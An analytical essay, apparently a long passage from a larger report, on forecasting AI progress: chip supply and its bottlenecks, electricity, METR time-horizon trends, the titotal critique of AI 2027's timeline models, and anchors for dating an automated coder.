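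These numbers are comparable only if both forecasters mean the same thing by an H100e. Dean converts chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. An H100 scores about 15,800. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts only 8-bit operations. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these a second, and 1,979 times 8 is 15,832, so the two units agree. They would differ for a chip that doesn't double its speed when the numbers are half as long, but most chips do.

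Coverage differs a little more. Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's power, while Epoch AI includes some of them, such as Google's TPU v5e, at a fifth. These weaker chips add up to roughly 0.8 million H100e by the end of 2024 in Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, too few to affect the comparison much. Most of Epoch AI's individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so 18 million is as close to 16 or 20 million as anyone could expect.

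The match is partly luck, however. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Dean started from 8.5 million but expected slower growth, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

The best guide for 2026 is a trend that Epoch AI published in October. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, and the 2026 and 2027 estimates in this table continue the trend from that figure.

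| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running, if installation takes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 49 million | 39 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 123 million | 98 million |

The trend may not hold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of slowing, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

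For total sales to reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, quarterly sales need to grow about 1.5-fold during that year. For 100 million H100e to be running by then, quarterly sales need to grow about 2.8-fold, slightly faster than the trend. Dean left the word "available" vague. If sales growth stays on trend, the forecast will be met easily if "available" means sold, and narrowly missed if it means running. Either way, the record so far gives little support for rejecting *AI 2027*'s dates because the world will have too few chips.

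The total stock of chips at first grows faster than sales, because it starts from almost nothing. Its growth then slows even if sales keep growing at the same rate. In the extrapolation above, growth in the stock falls from threefold in 2025 to about 2.5-fold in 2026 for this reason. The drop from Epoch AI's earlier trend for the total stock, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the newer figure of 2.5-fold therefore does not by itself mean that chipmaking has slowed sharply.

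The H100e is also an incomplete measure for forecasting automated research, because it measures arithmetic, while running a trained model also depends on how quickly chips can read memory and exchange data. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e may therefore be right about the chips but underestimate how many AI workers they can run.

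### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, prints circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its output depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

AI chip production has had plenty of room to grow because it started out using few of the most advanced wafers. Dean estimated that AI chips used no more than 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. That is roughly a doubling every year, and two more doublings would take the share to nearly half in 2027. Dean expected it to stay below about 40%.

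AI's share of advanced wafers can't keep doubling for long after that. Once AI chip buyers have taken most of the capacity they can outbid phone and computer makers for, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as total fab capacity. Dean expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, and that a new fab takes four or five. AI's wafer share is worth tracking because it shows how much more capacity AI chips could take from other products.

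**Packaging** is much closer to its limit. It joins the finished logic to its memory, usually by a TSMC process called CoWoS, and the same four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Analysts put that capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, or almost fivefold over the two years, so packaging lines can evidently be built faster than fabs. Dean had assumed twofold growth, then reduced it to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to package. The simplest way to check that assumption is to compare monthly wafer capacity at the end of each year.

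The third ingredient is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and AI accounted for more than 90% of it by value in 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on production as of late 2025. Micron has estimated the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Those figures combine price with volume, so they can rise in a shortage even if output doesn't. Shipments in gigabytes would be a better measure of supply.

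The memory shortage has also reached other industries, because the companies that make HBM also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips drove up prices in all three industries in 2025. That December, a Micron executive described the gap between supply and demand as the most significant in 25 years in the business. Higher phone prices are poor evidence that AI chip production will fall short, because they result partly from AI companies getting the memory.

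Reports that AI companies can't buy enough chips are similarly easy to misread. They show that supply is falling behind demand, but Dean's forecast could still come true because it already assumed that packaging and memory would limit production. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on the 2026 buildout and said new manufacturing capacity takes years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The price of renting AI chips also rose about 30% in the early months of 2026.

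### Data centres and electricity

Chips need a data centre and electricity before anyone can use them. According to Epoch AI, a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, and a very large one, or the power plant to run it, takes about two to three years. Build times vary widely, though. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take four or five years.

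Announced capacity is a bad guide to what will exist, so power already connected and running is the better figure to track. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts (GW) in operation at its Texas site, against a projected total of more than 9 GW by 2029.

Electricity is also where Dean's forecast was furthest off. Dean expected AI data centres to require 15 GW at the end of 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, their capacity was about 30 GW. Dean's chip count was about right, so the error must be mostly in the power per chip. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e for chips made in 2025. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100e, or 1,100 watts each, probably excluding cooling.

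Dean projected that the 100 million H100e in 2027 would need 62 GW. If the real requirement is still twice his projection by then, they will need about 124 GW. The gap should narrow as companies install newer chips, since leading designs become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Still, forecasters who rely on Dean's chip count shouldn't also rely on his 62 GW figure.

Local grids may struggle to supply growth on this scale. Northern Virginia is the largest data-centre hub in the United States. In 2024, its main electricity provider expected demand from data centres to grow fourfold over fifteen years, or about 10% a year, according to Epoch AI. Disputes can also delay a grid connection. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania site, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs.

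Forecasts for the next decade would require far more electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI capacity will reach 370 GW in 2031, even though it assumes that a shortage of EUV machines will cut annual growth to 1.25-fold. It attributes a little under 70% of that capacity, or about 250 GW, to the United States. Epoch AI put the total capacity of US power plants at around 1,200 GW in 2024, so AI would need the equivalent of about a fifth of it. Anyone using a compute forecast for the 2030s has to explain where that power will come from.

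Power may be the easier problem. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that it is less of a bottleneck than people think, and had earlier estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power AI chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. A company that has paid for the chips can afford to build its own gas or solar plant if the grid operator makes it wait. Even then, a rapid expansion of gas or solar would take three to five years from the decision to build.

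### Why the tightest limit sets the pace

Every working AI chip needs logic, packaging, memory and a powered place to run. To a first approximation, then:

new compute in a year = the smallest amount that any one of these inputs can support

Suppose the world has enough wafers for 100 million H100e in a year, enough packaging for 35 million, enough memory for 30 million and enough powered space for 40 million. It will add 30 million, because memory is the limit. Doubling the wafers or proving that electricity is plentiful would not change that total. Doubling the memory would add only 5 million, because packaging would then be the limit.

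Unlike the inputs to effective compute, where better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, the inputs to hardware can't replace one another. Surplus wafers can't make up for missing memory. The forecast therefore fails if any one input falls short, and defending it requires showing that all of them will suffice. In practice this is a little too strict, because buyers adapt, for example by outbidding phone makers for memory or replacing old chips with efficient ones when they can't get more power.

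Epoch AI applied the same reasoning in 2024 when it estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. It considered four limits separately:

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, across a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model during training. Larger models need more steps in sequence, which limits how much computing fits into a run of a few months. The study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. In its forecast, power would run short before chips, so even raising the latency limit tenfold would not have changed this estimate.

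The study's power estimate, which allowed for roughly 30 GW of AI capacity in the United States by 2030, now looks too low. The whole world had about 30 GW by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, which would already put American capacity above 20 GW. Meanwhile, packaging and memory became the main limits on production. The study was right to look for the tightest limit, but that limit can change within a year or two, so a forecast needs to name one for each period it covers. On present evidence, memory and packaging are the most likely limits for 2026, and wafers become more likely after 2027. Electricity could become the tightest limit instead if grid delays get worse.

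### Longer lead times and outside money

Even if every shortage eventually ends, waiting for new capacity can slow growth. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. A company spending less than $30 million on compute can rent chips almost at once. One spending $3 billion may need a new data centre, and a $300 billion investment may require new fabs. Across this range, a ten-thousandfold increase in spending adds four or five years of waiting, or about a year for each tenfold increase.

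The delay matters because investors don't know what more compute will earn. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund perhaps a tenfold one, see how the products sell, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the one before. If OpenAI had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, its rate when Epoch AI was writing, it would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

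Epoch AI acknowledged that investors might learn to predict returns without waiting for sales, and that companies could start on permits before they had the money. Colossus also shows how much time a determined builder can save. The slowdown hasn't yet appeared at OpenAI, whose president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. But this is weak evidence against the argument, which applies mainly to projects large enough to need new fabs. A fab that a company starts planning today won't produce chips until about 2031. The argument should therefore carry little weight in a forecast about 2027, when nearly all chips will come from existing factories, and much more in one about the early 2030s.

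Money may run short sooner. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $1 trillion a year in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks it will approach that rate in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

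The ratio of capital spending to operating cash flow shows how much the buildout depends on the confidence of lenders and shareholders. If they lost confidence, companies could cut orders for chips, buildings and power equipment at the same time. Projects close to completion would probably still open, so the effect on working compute might take a year or more to appear.

### One shock, several shortages

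A crisis in Taiwan would be more abrupt. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly on the island, and also packages them with memory. A blockade, war or major earthquake could stop wafer production and packaging at the same time, and Korean and American memory makers would have nowhere to send most of their HBM.

A forecaster who treats supply risks with a shared cause as independent will get the wrong answer. Suppose a Taiwan crisis has a 5% chance of occurring in a given year and would stop both wafer production and packaging. Treating the two stoppages as independent gives almost a 10% chance that at least one happens and a 0.25% chance that both do. The correct figure is 5% in each case, so assuming independence nearly doubles the estimated chance of any stoppage and understates the chance of both by a factor of 20.

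Other producers couldn't fill the gap quickly. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so its chips come from a separate supply chain, but they made up only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and another would take four or five years.

If production in Taiwan stopped at the beginning of 2027 and didn't resume that year, the world would have around 50 million H100e, plus whatever the remaining producers could add. That is about half of Dean's forecast for December. Existing chips would keep running, and the last deliveries would go into data centres over the following months, so AI companies' compute would grow at first and then barely grow at all.

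## Scaling: how much capability more compute buys

Forecasters who say that scaling will continue may be making three claims. The first is that developers will keep getting more compute, which depends on chips, power and money. The second is that more effective compute will keep raising AI's scores on tests of ability. The third is that a particular score means AI has reached the milestone being forecast. Any of these can hold while the others fail. For example, compute could triple every year while scores level off, or an AI could pass every test in a suite and still be unable to replace a company's programmers.

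### What a time horizon measures

Most arguments about scores and milestones now involve the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure it come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times.

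Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. Its equation amounts to this:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half), and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply a k of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours.

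The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR times people who are new to the work, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

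### The trend, and a test that AI outgrew

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and later doublings came faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

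By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take 13 months. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

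*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is their 50% horizon, they are close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given them only a 20% chance of exceeding by the end of the year.

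The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that shift would change a forecast date by only about four months. The paper did not test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

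A tenfold increase in the horizon isn't always the same improvement either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models had horizons of 2 to 30 minutes, but it can't explain the fast doublings since GPT-5, whose horizon was already above two hours.

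Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, the way the Celsius scale does for heat. If so, the graph can't show that ability itself is growing exponentially. A forecaster can still ask when the horizon will reach a particular value, provided that value means something.

### Steady doublings or faster ones

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under the "superexponential" growth that *AI 2027*'s forecasters considered, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the present doubling time is T, the time needed for n doublings is:

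steady: n × T

10% faster each time: 10 × T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n rises, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the second expression never exceeds 10 × T. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if doublings are steady | Date if each takes 10% less time |
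|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| One year | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| Ten years | 9.0 | July 2029 | September 2028 |
| A thousand years | 15.6 | July 2031 | April 2029 |

Choosing the faster curve brings a one-year horizon forward by only four months, but a thousand-year horizon by more than two years. Two forecasters who disagree about the curve should therefore ask each other how long a horizon the milestone requires. If both think a year is enough, they probably don't need to settle which curve is right. The choice mattered far more in 2025, when horizons were so short that even a one-year horizon was many doublings away.

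Doublings may also get faster because AI is helping with AI research. Forecasters who add this effect to a trend that already includes it will count it twice. The AI Futures Project found a version of this mistake in its own model in August 2026. The model used the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, which made some predicted dates too early.

### titotal's critique and the reply

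In 2025, titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, criticized the faster curve in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal worked through the code behind *AI 2027*'s forecast of superhuman coders. Its two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave the faster curve about a 40% chance. They started the curve in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite within 45 months.

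That limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. One reader changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Titotal acknowledged that an approximation can behave absurdly in extreme cases and still be useful over a few years. Such an approximation still needs good evidence for those years.

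titotal found the forecasters' reasons weak. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. This would make progress on a graph of release dates look faster than it really was, so it counted against their conclusion. They also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this because an amateur can follow tutorials for a week-long job, while a year-long one requires experience, and AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The recent speedup in the trend could equally have been a one-time gain or a move to a new, steady pace.

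The data couldn't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 points then on METR's graph, and both curves fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, titotal's dates for superhuman coders ranged from 2026 to 2035, and on one curve they never arrived.

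Other objections were about differences between the text and the code. The forecasters' preferred method began by predicting when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In the text, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used dates each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table in the write-up, but still thought the text was misleading.

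The team had also published a graph of the faster curve alongside METR's data, but neither forecaster's model had produced that graph. According to its caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest AI models in METR's data. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was certainly evidence against the graph, which showed four hours by the end of 2025, and one reader of tdo's post took it as strong evidence against *AI 2027* itself.

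Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph wasn't representative of the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that it might be better to remove RE-Bench. They also agreed to explain that forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates, and that even the "exponential" case accelerated once it included AI's help with research.

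The forecasters kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and called their model the "least bad" available. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement when the data leave out something important. He argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks should be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, though he conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary. He thought that even someone who was confident that growth had no built-in acceleration, but accepted the rest of the model, should give superhuman coders by the end of 2027 more than a 10% chance. He later added that changes prompted by the critique might move his median significantly.

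titotal was right that the evidence of 2025 could not pick out this curve, and Lifland's defence rests on judgement more than on the data. That doesn't make the forecast worthless, but readers should have given it the weight they give to informed opinion.

The newer data count against a return to seven-month doublings, but they don't show whether doubling times are still shrinking. If doublings had started at 4.5 months in spring 2025 and each had taken 10% less time than the one before, their average up to November 2026 would have been 3.6 months. That matches the reported figure, if the figure covers roughly the same period. But a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would match it too. The length of the most recent doubling would distinguish the two, since it should now be about 2.5 months if doubling times are shrinking at that rate.

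### If compute growth slows

Both curves extend a trend from years when compute was growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if money or hardware ran short and that growth slowed. Their argument starts with one equation:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the accumulated gain from better algorithms. A × C is effective compute, which F converts into a horizon.

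Another equation describes where better algorithms come from:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. More experiments speed up progress, but ideas become harder to find as A rises, which slows progress down. The exponents λ and β set the strength of these two effects, respectively. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, the effects eventually balance, and A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

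Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g. Then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in training compute. Because the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

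A compute slowdown slows effective compute growth more in this model than in one that treats algorithmic progress as independent. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, which is the note's rough estimate. Cutting compute growth to twofold a year halves it in orders of magnitude. The last column shows how long effective compute takes to grow ten-thousandfold.

| Case | Yearly growth of effective compute | Wait |
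|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 14-fold | 3.5 years |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 7-fold | 4.7 years |
| Compute slows and algorithms slow with it | 3.7-fold | 7.0 years |

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the uninterrupted trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than it would on that trend. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

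The researchers tested the relationship by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family used the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come mainly from compute. A single slope, shared by both families and all the benchmarks, explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizon, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The fit flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers did not consider it decisive. The test also supports only the first equation. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it can't show whether experiments or researchers drive algorithmic progress, and the size of the delay depends heavily on the answer.

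The researchers stated this condition. Their model leaves out labour, human or AI, and therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research keep improving algorithms without more chips. In an appendix, they added human researchers and found the same proportionality if growth in staff and compute slows down together. If AI supplies much more research labour, the 2033 date no longer follows.

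The formula is already hard to reconcile with events. In the note's data, OpenAI's compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so tenfold annual growth in the horizon would require about tenfold annual growth in compute. But OpenAI's spending on compute was only on course to triple in 2026. Cheaper processing narrows that gap but is unlikely to close it.

Part of the explanation may be reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of compute and companies could no longer expand it so cheaply. METR's November update shows no slowdown yet.

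According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, though the public version omits the evidence for this. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research now explained most of it. If so, the note's assumption that labour can be ignored already did not hold at Anthropic.

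The 2033 date is also outdated. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach one-month tasks in July 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The note is now more useful for longer horizons, and for forecasters who expect AI's help with research to be limited by the number of experiments it can run.

### Does a long horizon make an automated coder?

A year-long horizon on METR's tasks would not show that AI could do every year-long job. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the AI agents it tested do worse on messier ones. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people still share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of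 the knowledge workforce.

The November update tested some of the missing skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on work that a program can check, so gains on that work may overstate how much AI has improved at choosing a research direction.

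Records of work inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. That gap is about seven doublings, or just over two years at the current pace. Naam also found OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly than the extrapolated one, so closing the gap could take considerably longer.

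Critics replied that the extrapolation may be poor, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no AI can have an 80% horizon. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the two kinds of horizon are interchangeable, but the figure of 133 is probably a poor measure of how far AI is from automating the work.

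Forecasters' own thresholds have differed almost as widely. For *AI 2027*, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Those thresholds are about six doublings apart, which would shift the forecast by almost two years at the current pace and nearly four at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median requirement for the Automated Coder (AC) from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. The AI Futures Project attributed the change to how impressive Opus 4.6 was. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated at the time, the lower requirement brings AC forward by about six months. He had also just shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which would bring AC forward another 15 months if it were ten doublings away. Opus 4.6 contributed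 to both changes, so an unusually good release can move the forecast twice. This is not necessarily double counting, since a model can be more useful than its score suggests.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and company revenue as anchors for AC because it had come to think time horizons had two large weaknesses. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did, and reasonable people disagreed strongly about the time-horizon curve.

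Kokotajlo's uplift estimates implied a wait of 21 months from August 2026, which puts AC in May 2028.

The estimates behind the present uplift of 2 vary widely. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

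The evidence for the growth rate is even thinner. Anthropic's staff surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues corrected for an unusually strong model in the later survey and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. They reasoned that exaggeration by staff would distort the growth rate only if it had grown between the surveys. But the earlier figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the rise may come from the change of method. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months instead, AC would arrive in November 2027.

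One reader objected that no speedup of human programmers proves that AI can work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of coding tasks instantly and people do the rest. Programmers are then 20 times as productive, but if the remaining 5% is essential, a company that dismissed them would produce nothing. The company would rather keep its programmers than its AI, so it would not have AC. The full simulation avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns to do every coding task. That may well be right, but data on speedups can't confirm it, so forecasters should also track how much coding AI completes without human help.

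For the revenue anchor, the group related the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain in the index, which was rising about 15 points a year. The group expected revenue to grow more slowly than the tenfold a year this implies, with a median estimate of five- to sevenfold. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the revenue that AC requires would move the forecast date by about 15 months. Revenue can also rise without any improvement in a company's models, because the company uses more of its chips to serve customers or earns more on each sale.

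All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head, so the agreement is some evidence that no single anchor is badly wrong. The evidence would be stronger if different people had produced the three estimates, but the same forecasters chose all the thresholds, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

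The anchors also share the simulation's projections of compute and algorithmic progress. An error in those projections would move all three dates together, so they would still agree. Suppose each anchor has an independent error of about one year, and all three share an error of about two years. A single anchor would then have a typical error of 2.2 years, and averaging all three would reduce it only to 2.1. Lifland suspected one such shared error, because the simulation assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. He thought modelling data separately would probably make the forecast a little later.

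New evidence soon moved the forecast much more than the agreement might have suggested. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. When Lifland and colleagues brought the SAR forecast forward to 2027 that November, Kokotajlo's median moved at least a year earlier in under three months.

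## Talent: researchers, where they work, and AI doing their work

A trend in time horizons already reflects researchers' work on better training methods. Extending the trend assumes that research labour will keep growing fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This assumption covers the number and quality of researchers, their movement between companies and countries, and the share of their work that AI can do. It's best to test these separately, because evidence about one often has little bearing on the others. For example, a visa rule may move researchers from one country to another without changing how many there are or how much of their work a coding model can do.

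### The argument that talent matters less than compute

When *AI 2027* came out, some readers complained that it underrated China, which has four times the population of the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that research methods leak quickly between labs, that the United States was probably ahead in methods, and that a shortage of compute for experiments makes extra researchers less valuable than they seem.

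Researchers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it or reading published papers, and companies hire each other's staff and ask them about technical secrets. The group thought this explained why the leading companies in both countries were within about a year of each other. It expected governments to tighten security but doubted they could stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028. Many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones.

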